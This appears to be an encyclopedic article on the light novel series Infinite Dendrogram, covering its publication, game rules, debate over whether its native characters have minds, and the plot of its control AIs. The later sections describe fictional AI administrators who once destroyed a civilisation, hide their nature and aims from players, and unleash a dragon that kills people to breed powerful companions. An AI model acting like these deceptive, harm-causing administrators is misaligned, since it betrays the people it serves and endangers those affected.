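# Infinite Dendrogram: artificial minds, a simulated world and the administrators' hidden plan

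## The series, its versions and the rules of its game

*Infinite Dendrogram* is an unfinished Japanese light novel series by Sakon Kaidou about an online game of the same name. Light novels are short illustrated novels that sell mainly to teenagers and young adults. The game is a VRMMO, a massively multiplayer online game that players enter through virtual reality and perceive with all five senses. Its non-player characters hold jobs, marry, go to war and bring home their dead. Its administrators, a group of artificial intelligences called the control AIs, hide what they are and what the game is for. The story therefore raises early on the questions of whether the inhabitants have minds and whether their world is a simulation at all.

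Each player in the game receives an Embryo, which is a companion, weapon or power. According to the fan-written Infinite Dendrogram Wiki, the game is named for the unlimited ways an Embryo can develop. A dendrogram is a branching diagram, like those biologists draw to show how species are related.

### Publication and adaptations

Kaidou began posting the story in 2015 on Shōsetsuka ni Narō ("Let's Become Novelists"), a Japanese website where anyone can publish fiction or read it for free. Publishers watch the site closely for stories to print. Pallis (2022), in *Books*, a review of the first volume for the distributor Anime Limited, mentions an afterword in which Kaidou recalls being surprised to find a publisher's offer in the inbox. The offer led to a print edition from Hobby Japan, which published volume 1 in November 2016 with illustrations by Taiki.

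The web serial is still running. The main print series has 23 volumes, the latest published in December 2025. Four more books are outside the main numbering: an extra volume from July 2020 and three specials. Two of the specials tell a single story, *The Southern Cross*, and the third, *The Legacy of a Genius*, came out in February 2026.

J-Novel Club began publishing *Infinite Dendrogram* in English as an e-book in July 2017, translated by Nick Nomura and Andrew Hodgson. The translation now runs about eight months behind the Japanese, with volume 23 released in July 2026 and the third special in October. The extra volume has no English edition. The paperbacks come out later than the e-books. Yen Press began publishing them in September 2019 and reached volume 22 in May 2026.

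Kami Imai has drawn a manga version for Hobby Japan's website Comic Fire since December 2016. It had reached sixteen volumes by August 2026. It adapts the novels slowly, and its twelfth volume ends at a point they reach in volume 5. J-Novel Club publishes it in English as *Infinite Dendrogram (Manga)*. A second manga, *Crow Record: Infinite Dendrogram Another*, with art by La-na, ran for four volumes from May 2019 to February 2021. It follows Juliet, a high-ranking duellist who is a minor figure in the early novels.

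The studio NAZ made the anime, and Tomoki Kobayashi directed it. Its thirteen episodes aired from January to April 2020 and cover the first five novels, but they leave out much of the material about what the game world really is.

Stories of this kind long predate Kaidou's. The SF Encyclopedia entry on the genre traces it to English-language cyberpunk. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), characters plugged their minds into a data network, and Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992) gave the name "Metaverse" to a persistent online world full of players' avatars. In Tad Williams's *Otherland* books, which began in 1996, players could become trapped in the network permanently. Japanese writers eagerly adopted the idea of trapped players. Its best-known use is in *Sword Art Online*, whose players cannot log out and die in reality if they die in the game. Otaku USA's *Anime Dives into Another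 VRMMO with Infinite Dendrogram Adaptation* compared Infinite Dendrogram to that series when the anime was announced.

The comparison is natural but a little misleading, because Kaidou's players can leave whenever they like. The hero logs out to eat dinner and go to university, then comes back. The mortal danger in *Infinite Dendrogram* falls on the people who live inside the game world.

### The premise

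In Kaidou's future, companies have by the 2030s sold virtual-reality games that supposedly take over all the senses. TV Tropes, a fan-written website that catalogues storytelling devices, describes these games as expensive ways to make oneself sick. *Infinite Dendrogram* goes on sale in 2043 and, unlike its predecessors, reproduces all five senses perfectly. It costs 10,000 yen, which Pallis remarks will probably be a small sum by then. Its maker guarantees that all players will share one server, and therefore one world, even if a hundred million sign up. Players can choose to see that world as realistic or as a two-dimensional cartoon. At first, hardly anyone believes the advertising.

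Reiji Mukudori, who is about to start university, buys the game nearly two years after its release. A talking cat named Cheshire, one of the control AIs, greets Reiji at the first login and explains the rules. Kaidou gives the scene, which includes the choice of hair colour and clothes, about a dozen pages, and Pallis found them a slog. Reiji picks the name Ray Starling (*mukudori* is the Japanese for starling) and chooses to begin in the Kingdom of Altar, a country of knights. Other countries have quite different themes, and Altar's enemy, the Dryfe Imperium, fights with giant robots.

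Ray's older brother Shu has played for much longer and acts as his guide. Shu wears a bear costume that hides his identity as the King of Destruction, one of the most powerful players in Altar. Soon after the brothers meet in the game, a knight named Liliana Grandria asks for help finding her little sister Milianne, who has wandered into an abandoned orchard full of monsters. Both sisters are non-player characters. Ray accepts the request as any player would accept a first quest, and nearly dies protecting Milianne.

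Others join Ray over the first two volumes. Rook Holmes, a newcomer whose parents were a detective and a thief, tames monsters and reads people with unusual skill. Marie Adler works as a journalist inside the game. Ray does not know that she is also the assassin who killed his character early in volume 1. Hugo Lesseps, a robot pilot from Dryfe, fights beside Ray against a gang of kidnappers in volume 2 and then appears on the opposing side.

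### Masters, tians and what death costs them

The game calls players *Masters* and natives of its world *tians*. Both take jobs, such as knight, priest or thief, in which they gain levels and learn skills. Ray's first job, Paladin, belongs to the same system as the jobs of the tian knights. Only Masters have Embryos, which make the average Master far more dangerous than the average tian and some Masters better craftsmen. According to TV Tropes, tians had their own economy before the Masters arrived, and goods made by Masters have since driven some tian producers out of business.

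Death is permanent for tians but not for Masters. A Master who dies drops some belongings at random, cannot log in for 24 hours, and then returns at a save point, a fixed place where the game restores players. Tian adventurers know the risk of dying, so many carry a magical storage box for corpses so that companions can take their remains back to their families.

According to TV Tropes, tian law allows one Master to kill another without legal consequence, but a Master who kills a tian commits a crime and can lose the use of that country's save points.

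Time passes three times as fast in the game as outside, so a one-day lockout for the player lasts three days in Altar. The nearly two years between the game's release and Ray's arrival were nearly six years for the tians. A Master who stays away for a month because of exams or work is gone for three months from a tian friend's point of view.

Most of the big fights in the early novels are attempts to keep particular tians alive, and a Master who dies is away for three days, longer than any of those fights lasts. If Ray dies while defending a city, Ray will come back to find it already saved or already destroyed. Pallis writes that death puts Ray in no jeopardy beyond "the inconvenience of some wasted time", which is true of Ray's own safety but understates what Ray can lose. Kaidou gets most of the tension in the series from the risk that Masters will survive but fail to protect what they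 are fighting for. Pallis does note that Ray comes to find the finality of tian deaths unbearable and starts to feel responsible for the people whose world the players are disrupting for fun.

### Embryos, and Nemesis in particular

The Infinite Dendrogram Wiki defines an Embryo as a "half-material and half-information symbiote". Every Master receives one as a seed on joining the game. In this zeroth form, it only observes the Master's behavior, experiences in the game, personality and bodily rhythms, and to some extent the surroundings. When it has enough information, it hatches into a shape and a power that suit the Master, and leaves a crest on the Master's body in place of the seed. Nobody can exchange an Embryo after it has hatched.

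The results vary enormously. Shu's Embryo is a battleship. Franklin, a scientist who serves Dryfe, has a huge monster with a factory on its back that manufactures smaller monsters. Figaro, the best duellist in Altar, is bedridden in real life, and Figaro's Embryo has replaced the avatar's heart. Players sort this variety into five common types:

| Type | What the Embryo is |
|---|---|
| Arms | a weapon, tool or artificial body part |
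| Guardner | a living creature that is not human |
| Chariot | a vehicle |
| Castle | a building |
| Territory | an effect over an area, with no physical body |

A few Embryos fall outside the five common types. The important one here is the Maiden, which can take the form of a human girl and speaks and thinks for itself. A Maiden also always belongs to one of the common types. Ray's Embryo, Nemesis, is a Maiden with Arms, a girl who can turn into a black greatsword. Hugo's companion Cyco, whose real name is Cocytus, is another Maiden. Maidens' powers tend towards what the wiki calls "giant killing", which means beating a much stronger opponent under some narrow condition.

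Nemesis hatches in volume 1, during the rescue in the orchard, and the way Ray wins that fight shows how closely an Embryo fits its Master. Embryos take their names from myth, religion or literature, and Nemesis was the Greek goddess of retribution. Her basic attack, Vengeance is Mine, grows stronger with the damage its target has done to Ray in the past 24 hours, including damage that a barrier or protective item absorbed. In the novel, as TV Tropes explains, Ray has by then unknowingly used up a fortune in rare items, and the blows they absorbed have been charging the attack. A beginner at level zero can therefore kill a monster that should be far out of reach. Shu, who is killing hundreds of the same monsters nearby, is impressed less by the strength of the blow than by the fact that Ray's character produced a power that depends on suffering for other people.

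An Embryo can then evolve through seven forms, each with more resources than the one before. The first three are low-rank and the next three are high-rank. The seventh, the highest that players know of, is called a Superior Embryo, and its Master is called a Superior.

Nemesis reaches her second form near the end of volume 1, on the road to the city of Gideon, where an ogre named Gardranda is choking Ray with poison gas. She becomes a halberd with a flag and gains an ability that reverses harmful conditions on Ray, so poison restores his health and a slowing spell would speed him up. The halberd hits less hard than the sword, so Ray has to choose between them. She later learns to copy one of an opponent's statistics, which uses up damage stored for Vengeance is Mine. Each new ability helps Ray in a fight he was losing when it appeared or might well lose next time, which fits the wiki's account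 of evolution as a response to the Master's character and effort.

The seventh form does not follow this pattern. According to the wiki, any Master can get an Embryo to the sixth form given enough time, but neither time nor effort guarantees the seventh. Players have no reliable explanation for why some people who have played since the first day are still at the sixth form while others became Superiors within months.

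### The war with Dryfe

Superiors matter to the tians because they decide wars, and Altar is losing one to Dryfe when Ray arrives. According to TV Tropes, the rules of war allow only Masters in a country's rankings to take part, together with their clans, which are organised groups of players. Dryfe's top-ranked Masters fought, but Altar's did not. Altar's tian knights, with their king on the battlefield beside them, had little hope of stopping their opponents and suffered terrible losses.

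In volumes 4 and 5, Dryfe tries to complete its defeat of Altar. Franklin, a Superior, attacks Gideon while the city is celebrating a duel between Figaro and Xunyu, a visiting Superior from the eastern empire of Huang He. Franklin also takes Altar's second princess, Elizabeth, hostage. Hugo joins the attack believing it will shorten the war and spare lives, but changes sides after learning that Franklin means to slaughter the townspeople. Shu drops the disguise and destroys the monster army with the battleship. Ray, whose Embryo is still low-rank, defeats a creature that Franklin designed to kill Ray, and earns the nickname "the Unbreakable".

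The anime stops there, but the novels continue. Volumes 8 and 9 cover newly unearthed ruins, and a peace conference in volume 13 breaks down into open fighting and an assault on Altar's capital. By then Ray has founded a clan, Death Period. Volumes 21 and 22 return to Gideon for a long series of tournaments.

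## How the tians and Embryos behave, and whether that shows they have minds

Ray takes the first tian he talks to for a fellow player. During the setup in volume 1, Cheshire mentions that every player will carry a crest on the left hand, and that without it nobody could tell players from non-player characters. Ray doubts anyone could make that mistake. Minutes later Liliana runs into him in Altea, Altar's capital, breaking his arm and leg. She heals him, apologises and asks whether he has seen her sister. Ray assumes the sisters play together, as he and Shu do. He learns that Liliana is a tian only when he reads the note she left him, which gives her rank in the royal guard and sets off a quest message. When he finds Shu, he half suspects he is talking to an imitation.

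Shu passes on the developers' official claim that tians' "personalities and ability to think are on the same level as humans." The developers are selling a game and hiding most of the facts about it, so their word is weak evidence. The claim also doesn't mention feeling, and a character could reason as well as any human yet experience nothing, in which case it wouldn't suffer when it died. It is harder to tell from tians' behaviour whether they have experiences than whether they are intelligent.

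### What tians do among themselves

Tian governments have problems that do not revolve around players. In volume 2, bandits thrive along Altar's border with Caldina, a desert country of merchants, because the main trade route from Gideon crosses it. Altar cannot send a large force to clear them out, since Caldina might treat that as an act of war. Whenever adventurers destroy one gang, another moves in. Before the peace conference in volume 13, Altimia has to settle her kingdom's terms and choose who will go with her, according to J-Novel Club's description. Tians have lighter concerns too, such as Liliana's fan club, which both tians and players belong to.

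The tians also think hard about the players. In *Interview with LN Translator Andrew Hodgson (Steiner)*, Cho asked what set the series apart, and Hodgson, who translates the novels into English, described one scene. A dangerous-looking stranger is marching towards a city, and the tian guards notice that the stranger is coming from allied territory. That would normally reassure them, but they know that Masters can contact each other on "the other side", meaning the real world, where players have phones and email. The stranger could have made a plan with the enemy there and chosen this route to take the city by surprise.

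No tian has ever seen the other side, so the guards have to imagine a place they cannot enter, work out what Masters could do there, and then consider how a hostile Master would exploit the guards' own expectations. A character reciting prepared lines could not do this. In volume 8, according to TV Tropes, a high tian official leaks information so that Masters will go and investigate an area, which shows that the official understands what makes players curious.

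TV Tropes counts at least 27 recorded marriages between tians and players, called Masters, by volume 6. The most recent had produced a child, which is nearly impossible because logging out removes everything belonging to the Master's body, so the Master must stay in the game until the pregnancy is far enough along. Ray, Nemesis and another player investigate this Master in volume 7. Such marriages are hard on both partners, because the Master may vanish for months of game time, and a Master whose tian spouse dies may be heartbroken enough to quit the game.

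### The rescue of Milianne

Ray knows very little about Milianne when he sets out to find her. Liliana has shown him a photograph, and Shu finds a note in the child's handwriting on the back of Liliana's own. Milianne wrote that the shops had run out of remberries, an expensive local fruit, so she was going to fetch some and taking incense to keep the insects away. Only while he and Milianne are running for their lives does Ray learn that it is Liliana's birthday and that Milianne wanted to bake her a remberry cake.

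After the rescue, it emerges that Shu caused the shortage by buying every remberry in the market that morning for Ray's welcome dinner. A child preparing for a birthday then found another source, which was full of monsters. Nobody had planned the quest as an adventure for a beginner. Shu tells Ray that incidents in the game normally happen for their own reasons, and a quest appears if a player happens to come across one. Unlike in older games, people in a quest can come to harm before the player completes it. Even important tians die: Altar has already lost its king, the commander of its knights and a sage revered as a hero.

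Ray's own risk is small, since pain is off by default and he can come back after a day. He is still terrified, because a giant centipede nearly thirty metres long is trying to eat him. Shu has given him a brooch that can absorb a fatal blow and four charms that each cut the damage of one attack by 90 per cent. Ray puts the brooch on Milianne, tells her to run and turns to face the centipede. The first hit leaves him with 5 of his 98 health points. He drinks a potion, takes another hit and drinks again. He shouts that he can survive three more "if you include the death penalty", counting the hit that kills him as one of the three.

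Milianne cannot make that calculation. When the centipede attacks her instead, the brooch saves her life and shatters, and Ray's last charm breaks as he catches her. She would not survive another blow. To Ray, her weight, warmth and breathing feel no different from a real child's.

Ray acts because a frightened child would be gone for good if she died, and he never decides that she is a person. Even then he tells himself that this world is a game to him and that it would not matter if he died. The reason he gives, here and twice earlier, is that her death would "leave a bad taste in my mouth". That sounds almost selfish, but it is probably an embarrassed teenager's way of describing compassion. Neither motive requires a theory of what tians are.

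### Players who care and players who do not

The Gouz-Maise episode in volume 2 makes it much harder for Ray to treat the game lightly. A woman asks Ray and Hugo to rescue her brother from a gang that kidnaps children. While Hugo attacks the gang's fortress from the front, Ray slips inside and discovers that several of the children are already dead and have been turned into undead monsters. He kills them out of mercy. The sorcerer behind the kidnappings, himself undead, is making a magical object called the Crystal of Resentment. After Ray kills him, the bandits who worked for him try to steal the crystal, but it kills them and fuses with their corpses into a new monster. The grudges of the dead take turns controlling it.

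Resentment is therefore a source of physical energy in this world. Ray later wears greaves that, according to TV Tropes, turn the negative emotions of people nearby into magical energy, so he grows stronger when a crowd panics. "Resentment" may be only the name of a number that the game keeps, but the game keeps such numbers for players too. When Ray runs from the centipede in volume 1, his status window lists an effect called Fear, and he is in fact afraid. A tian's terror could likewise be both an entry in the game's records and something the tian feels.

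Franklin's attack on Gideon sets two players from the same side against each other. Hugo joined the attack to spare tian lives, while Franklin is willing to take as many as possible. Franklin's ruthlessness need not come from a belief that tians aren't real, because he treats players badly too. TV Tropes describes how, after another player killed him, Franklin waited at that player's save point and killed the player repeatedly until they quit the game. Because he is so vindictive towards people who are undoubtedly real, Franklin is a poor representative of the view that tians are only characters.

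A better example is Samuru, who took part in a group discussion of volume 1, Beneath the Tangles' *BtT Light Novel Club Chapter 5* (2018). Samuru says that this is a game, that nobody in it really dies, and that players who like conquering countries should go ahead. Samuru would hesitate to kill other players' characters, though, because a real person has spent a long time building each one. This ethic is consistent, since it protects whoever certainly has something to lose and leaves people free to enjoy pretending to be villains. Many members of the player-killing clans do this while being kind and hard-working in real life. Cheshire also invites such role-playing in volume 1 when, asked what the goal of the game is, he tells Ray that he may be a hero or a demon king, a good person or an evil one.

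The other readers defend Ray. TWWK calls tians "practice people" and says that how players treat them shapes character, with kindness making a player more compassionate and cruelty making them a worse person. This would hold even if tians had no minds, and Samuru partly agrees, saying that kindness is good even towards computer-generated characters. Annalyn thinks Ray would need a possibly unhealthy detachment to treat the life of someone so lifelike as worthless. She also distrusts the developer, so she thinks it is safest to take tians seriously until somebody finds out what they are.

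### Nemesis, the Maidens and Gardranda

Ray spends far more time with Nemesis than with any tian, and she rarely just goes along with him. Within about an hour of hatching, she takes offence at a thought he did not say aloud, calls a single remberry a poor reward for saving a child's life, and complains that she cannot drink alcohol because her Master is under age. The idea that she might one day evolve into a tank frightens her. She is also afraid of the zombies in the labyrinth under Altea's royal cemetery, and Ray calms her by polishing her blade. According to the Infinite Dendrogram Wiki, she lectures him about wasting money on gacha, machines that dispense random prizes.

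Nemesis can also act without Ray. When the Gouz-Maise monster injures him, she carries him to safety, then goes back to fight it alone without being ordered to. According to the wiki, she can use only a few of her skills by herself. She risks less than a tian would, though, because a broken Embryo repairs itself over time.

Whether this makes Nemesis a separate person is less clear than it is for Milianne, because the game formed her by observing Ray. At Beneath the Tangles, TWWK thought a romance between them would be troubling partly because she is "partially Ray himself". Annalyn was not convinced, and pointed out that Nemesis often misjudges what Ray means even though she anticipates him well in battle. That is a good reason to think of her as someone else, since a mere reflection of Ray would not misunderstand him, especially one that can read his mind. But Annalyn also suspected that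 the misunderstandings were there to create some friction between the two characters. A game designer who wanted players to grow fond of their Embryos might well add such friction too.

Nemesis says she is not human, whatever form she takes. Cheshire later tells Ray that Maidens work the same way as the administrators, which at least puts Nemesis among the most capable minds in the game.

According to the Infinite Dendrogram Wiki, Maidens tend to appear in response to a sense of crisis, and their Masters believe, in the back of their minds, that lives in the game, including those of tians, matter as much as lives outside it. Hugo, who also has a Maiden, tells Ray much the same in volume 2. This belief seems to be built into the power of Hugo's Embryo, Cocytus, who freezes opponents faster the more of their own kind they have killed. The male counterpart of a Maiden is an Apostle, which tends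 to arise from a sense of duty and usually belongs to someone who despises the game. Fewer than one Embryo in a thousand is an Apostle.

Ray had told himself that this was only a game moments before a Maiden, Nemesis, hatched from his hand. If the wiki is right, she revealed that he already believed it was more than a game, though he had not yet admitted it. But her appearance isn't evidence that he was right. An Embryo takes shape from its Master's mind, so a Master who was wrong about tians could get a Maiden just as easily as one who was right. The wiki also says that players whose Embryos replace parts of their bodies tend to see the game as reality and are dissatisfied with their lives outside it. Some people may believe in the tians because they need the game world to be real.

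Lifelike behaviour may lead players to see minds where there are none, but players can also miss a mind behind monstrous behaviour, as they evidently do with Gardranda, the ogre whom Ray kills on the road to Gideon in volume 1. She is a boss monster who breathes poison, so players have every reason to treat her as an obstacle, and nobody in the fight asks whether she has a mind. Ray's prize for killing her is a pair of magical bracers. While unconscious during the Gouz-Maise fight, he dreams that a strange girl, probably Gardranda, is watching one of his childhood memories. In its description of volume 9, J-Novel Club says that a demon lies dormant in the bracers and is waiting "for her time to show herself."

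### What a sceptic can still answer

The tians' lifelike appearance is weaker evidence of minds than it seems. They look lifelike to Ray because he chose the realistic display, and Annalyn observed that this setting is part of why they strike him as people. Another player standing beside him could see Milianne as a cartoon without anything about her having changed, so her looks cannot be what makes her a person.

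Some of the evidence that tians lack minds is weak too. They have levels and health points, and a window announces when they join a party, but the same is true of Ray, a human player.

A sceptic could make a stronger reply by pointing to the control AIs, at least thirteen of which run the game. As Ray understands the term in volume 1, a control AI has a supercomputer for a brain and could manage the networks of a small country. One of them might be playing all the tians at once, as a novelist writes the dialogue of every character. The guards' reasoning about the other side would then be genuine, but it would be the AI's reasoning, and there would be no separate guard who could be killed.

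Milianne's behavior is a problem for this theory. She wrote a note to her sister when no player was watching, for reasons unrelated to players, and went to the orchard because of a shortage that Shu had accidentally caused. An AI playing her part would have to give her memories, affections and plans of her own and maintain them even when no player was watching, and do the same for everyone else in seven countries. A machine that powerful could do this, but doing so would come close to creating the separate minds that the theory was meant to make unnecessary.

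The tians' behaviour is good evidence that they are intelligent and reasonable evidence that they are distinct individuals. It cannot establish that they feel anything, even if Ray were to watch Liliana for years. Nobody can observe another human's feelings either, but humans know that they have the same kind of body and brain as each other, and Ray does not know what a tian is made of.

Because tians die permanently, Ray has a reason to care about them before he knows whether they have minds. If he protects Milianne and she feels nothing, he has wasted at most a day of play, but if he abandons her and she does feel, a child has died in terror and he can never put it right. Even a modest chance that she has a mind is therefore enough reason to protect her. Permanence alone is not enough, since a deleted file is also gone for good, and a player who was certain that tians felt nothing would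 have no more reason to mourn a tian than a file. The argument also depends on how much is being asked. Annalyn would protect tians to be safe, but she would be concerned if Ray fell in love with Nemesis, and would want him to remember what Nemesis really is.

Other people's grief matters even if a player is certain that tians have no minds. In the prologue of volume 16, a new player sits with a starving girl and tries to believe that she has fallen asleep. Her eyes are open, the sand near her mouth does not stir, and the player can find no pulse. The player's horror is real whether or not the girl had a mind, and so is the grief of a Master whose tian spouse has died, perhaps because another player wanted to relieve stress.

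## The control AIs: what they are and what they conceal

Players know from the start that artificial intelligences run *Infinite Dendrogram*. The day after its release, a man named Lewis Carroll gave a broadcast as the lead developer, explaining the Embryo and promising players "truly infinite possibilities". His name should have made people curious, since it was the pen name of the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* (1865). Most of the control AIs take their names from the same author's books, so the names look like a designer's joke.

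The administrators divide the work of running the world among themselves:

| Administrator | Duty |
|---|---|
| Alice | players' avatars |
| Humpty Dumpty | Embryos |
| Jabberwock | boss monsters |
| Caterpillar | the environment |
| Red King | the prison, and criminals' save points |
| Tweedledum and Tweedledee | quests and events |
| Cheshire | greeting new players |

Cheshire shares the job of greeting. Humpty Dumpty, for instance, welcomed Shu when the game opened.

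According to the Infinite Dendrogram Wiki, Red King appears as a nervous young man and runs the Gaol, where criminal Masters serve their sentences under rules he alone controls. He also restricts the save points criminals can use. He is conscientious, but he tends to underestimate what other people achieve by working together because he can do so much by himself.

Tweedledum and Tweedledee announce quests to Masters, calculate their difficulty and plan where monsters will appear during special events. Tweedledum seems serious and his little sister carefree, but the Infinite Dendrogram Wiki calls this a facade. Together they are an Embryo that used to be a machine, and they care only about fulfilling their purpose. Their duties fit Shu's explanation to Ray in volume 1 that incidents in the game normally have their own causes, so the twins only had to notice Milianne's trip to the orchard,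 judge the danger and send Ray a message.

Humpty Dumpty looks after Embryos before players receive them. Volume 11 opens in April 2045 with Humpty at work in the Cistern, a transparent, ever-growing seabed under faintly blue fluid. Small identical orbs rise from the bottom and vanish partway up. Each orb is an Embryo in its zeroth form, waiting for a player whose mind it can read. Humpty protects the orbs from any other influence until they have players. She also keeps records of every Embryo since the game began, including a book listing those that have reached the seventh form.

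Volume 11 gives the number of control AIs as thirteen, with Humpty as no. 2 and Cheshire as no. 13. According to the Infinite Dendrogram Wiki, Red King arrived in this world with thirteen others, which makes fourteen. The twins, two characters who share the number eleven, might explain the difference, but the wiki also has them arriving with thirteen others, which would make fifteen characters if they count as two. An editor may have copied the sentence from one article to the other, or a fourteenth Embryo may have arrived and never become an administrator. Thirteen is the better figure for the administrators because it comes from Kaidou's own text.

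### What the books disclose, and in what order

Cheshire gives an early hint when he tells Ray that Maidens work the same way as the administrators. The remark is at least as informative about Cheshire as it is about Nemesis, Ray's own Maiden, though Ray could take it to be about her. A Maiden is a type of Embryo, so if the administrators work the same way, they may be Embryos too, and "control AI" may describe their job rather than what they are. Every Embryo Ray knows of has a Master, which raises the question of who Cheshire's Master was.

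In volumes 8 and 9, Ray and his allies fight around newly unearthed ruins in Quartierlatin, a county in the north-east of Altar. The ruins hold weapons from a lost civilisation. J-Novel Club's description of volume 9 mentions a superweapon "built to be the hope of ancient humanity" that is about to awaken. People who call a weapon their hope must have had an enemy they expected to lose to without it. A player could easily miss this and dismiss the ruins as ordinary scenery, since fantasy games are full of ruins with dangerous machines.

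That enemy was the administrators. The fullest account of the war comes from the Infinite Dendrogram Wiki, which does not cite particular volumes for it. Each control AI began as an unknown person's Embryo and eventually evolved beyond the seventh form, becoming an Infinite Embryo. About 2,000 years ago, these Infinite Embryos arrived in the world where the game is now set and began destroying its advanced civilisation. The inhabitants called them the Incarnations. After conquering the continent, they restructured the world to suit their own plan. According to the wiki, their reasons for the destruction are unknown.

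Red King was the Incarnation of the Birdcage. According to the Infinite Dendrogram Wiki, his powers all work on space. He can cut almost anything in two by slicing the space it occupies, or anchor a region of space so that an attack has to break or bypass the anchor to get through. He can also expand the space in an area without adding air, which creates a vacuum. The others put him in charge of a prison, which suits these powers. Tweedledum and Tweedledee were the Incarnation of Domination. They calculated so well that they saw through every plan their opponents made, as if they could predict the future. They now use this ability to work out how difficult quests will be.

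Volume 11 describes a much more recent act by the administrators. In November 2044, before Ray starts playing, control AI no. 4 releases a monster in the mountains on Altar's northern border. No. 4 is evidently Jabberwock, since the monster comes from no. 4's own vault, where it was kept frozen in time. A log of the operation describes the release as the third intervention "for the purpose of creating more Superiors."

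The monster is Gloria, a golden dragon with three heads that stands perhaps 200 metres tall. The first to meet it is Drag-Volt, the Lightning Dragon King, who has spent five centuries killing dragons that might attack people, partly to prevent a war between the two. His best attack melts the surrounding mountains and leaves Gloria unharmed. Drag-Volt guesses that some unknown skill is protecting it. He roars to his father and brothers to watch closely and learn the secret from his death. Then he charges, and Gloria kills him at once.

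Below the mountains, Duke Lunnings, a tian noble, is inspecting an unusually good wheat harvest. He is looking forward to a visit from his friend Drag-Volt, who likes to attend human festivals disguised as a man. Then the mountainside turns brown and the decay spreads into the fields. Five Masters, all above level 300, hurry towards it and die as soon as they get near the rotting trees. The duke sees Gloria climb over the ridge with Drag-Volt's body in its jaws and orders everyone to run.

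The five Masters can log in again a day later, but Drag-Volt cannot come back, and neither would the duke's people. J-Novel Club's description of volume 11 refers to three Masters who might stop Gloria if they can work together, and Shu is one of those who challenge it. The operation therefore did what Jabberwock needed by forcing some of Altar's strongest players into a fight they might lose, with a country's people depending on them.

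Humpty giggles as she remembers all this. Kaidou explains that she is laughing at something Shu said to the dragon, not at those it killed, which makes her less cruel but not much less disturbing. Kaidou first writes that Humpty, unlike Alice or Caterpillar, does not interact with what she manages, but later in the same passage writes that she has watched Shu get caught up in one event after another and has even led him to some of them.

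Volume 14 includes a chapter on the first monster of Gloria's class, and volume 15, *GAME OVER*, brings the ancient conflict into the present. One of its chapters is named after an "Incarnation of Maelstroms", and another calls the setting "The Game Board They Know as This World". According to J-Novel Club's description, the volume has a confrontation that may begin to reveal the world's mysteries. The questions in the description are what the control AIs are, what "the true nature of the Arch Sage" is and how people in the game can avoid "the ultimate Game Over".

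Altar had lost its revered Arch Sage before Ray arrived. A question about the sage's true nature implies that the kingdom did not know whom it was mourning. It also makes the sage a counterpart to the administrators, with a hidden identity and knowledge of what the world is. Anyone who knew what the Incarnations had done would have good reason to oppose them, and need not be a villain to do so. Their opposition could still endanger ordinary tians, who live in the world the Incarnations rebuilt and might not survive an attack on those who run it.

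### A hundred Superiors, and what might follow

Kaidou states outright in the opening of volume 11 that one of the administrators' goals is to create a hundred Superior Embryos. To reach that number, the administrators try various ways of making Embryos evolve, most notably by releasing monsters like Gloria. Kaidou explains there that even extreme sacrifice and suffering can produce Superiors.

The word "even" implies that there are gentler ways. However, the administrators do not seem to have any reliable method, or they would not need to keep experimenting. Jabberwock could therefore be sure that the dragon Gloria would kill people, but not that anybody would reach the seventh form.

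The opening of volume 11 describes the hundred Superiors as one goal among others and does not explain what happens once they exist. The administrators would most likely then try to raise some of them beyond the seventh form to produce new Infinite Embryos. The administrators developed that way themselves, and no player has come closer to doing so than the Superiors. This is an inference, though, and a hundred Superiors would have other uses, such as serving as a formidable army if the administrators expected an enemy of their own.

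Much of the game's design makes sense if its purpose is to grow Embryos. An Embryo takes its shape from its Master, so administrators who wanted many different Embryos would need many different people. A cheap game with room for everyone on one server is a good way to attract them. Giving them all the same goal would be a mistake, which may be why Cheshire leaves Ray free to choose his own. Humpty's care in protecting the zeroth forms also fits, because an Embryo would reflect its Master less if an administrator had influenced it first.

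According to the Infinite Dendrogram Wiki, when a Master dies for good, presumably meaning that the human player dies, their Embryo's resources crystallise into new Embryos in the zeroth form. Even an Embryo that never got past its first form leaves at least two. An accident sometimes spoils this process and produces an aborted egg, which Jabberwock keeps and uses to make unique boss monsters. Not all unique boss monsters can have begun this way, since Drag-Volt is one and has a father and brothers. But if Gardranda did, the girl in Ray's dream would be easier to explain, because she would have come from the same kind of seed as Nemesis.

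The wiki also mentions an earlier generation of Embryos. Unlike most of today's Embryos, they did not improve their Masters' statistics, because only the present generation has grown up in a world where Masters can take jobs. Nemesis closely resembles an earlier Embryo named Persephone, who seems to have been her predecessor. If this is right, Embryos had Masters before the game existed, and the administrators are continuing something much older than the game, which launched in 2043.

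Quests and monsters give Masters reasons to fight, and because Masters cannot die, they can fight desperately as often as they like. Failure still hurts them because tians can die. If an administrator wanted Masters to make sacrifices and suffer, letting them befriend tians would be a very effective way to achieve it.

Wars would serve the plan in the same way, but that doesn't show that the administrators start them. When Jabberwock released Gloria, Altar and Dryfe were on good terms, and Duke Lunnings was considering a gift to mark the choice of a new ruler in Dryfe. By the time Ray arrives, the two countries are at war. A disaster on the border could well have made Altar a more tempting target. But the only purpose the log records for the release is to create Superiors, and tian rulers can start wars without help, so the administrators may only need to let them.

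### Who knows what, and who could lose most

Players know that AIs run the game and that their Embryos develop by observing them, but not that someone is counting the Superiors or that an administrator may have arranged a disaster to increase their number. Their consent is therefore incomplete, even though they can leave at any time. A player who bought the game for adventure might feel differently about it after learning that a battle was meant to terrify them. Ray would have a harder problem if he learned this, because he needs Nemesis to evolve so that he can protect tians, but each step she takes towards the seventh form also helps the administrators whose plan endangers the tians.

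The tians know less about the plan than the players do, and they lose more by it because they cannot log out. When the mountain starts to rot, Duke Lunnings suspects a poisonous dragon called a King Basilisk, then a more powerful boss monster. He has no reason to suspect the control AIs. He had worried when Masters began arriving in large numbers three years earlier, but they have helped with the harvest and killed several dragons, and he now considers them a blessing. Jabberwock sent Gloria to his lands to make Masters like them stronger, and nobody asked the tians whether they would accept that risk.

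According to the Infinite Dendrogram Wiki, an Infinite Embryo can outlive its Master and last indefinitely as long as its core is intact. If the core shatters, the Embryo can be rebuilt only while its Master is alive. The wiki compares the control AIs to Embryos that have outlived their Masters, so their own Masters are presumably dead. In that case, Cheshire can die as permanently as Milianne can, and the superweapon in Quartierlatin was a threat to him too.

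This gives the administrators a selfish motive for secrecy. They are raising a hundred of the most powerful people in the world, many of whom care about tians, and those people might turn on the administrators if they learned what happened 2,000 years ago. A better reason to keep part of the plan secret is that some players would torment tians or one another if they knew that suffering could produce a Superior. But this would justify hiding only how Embryos evolve, not who sent Gloria, and it is a poor excuse for administrators who use the same method themselves.

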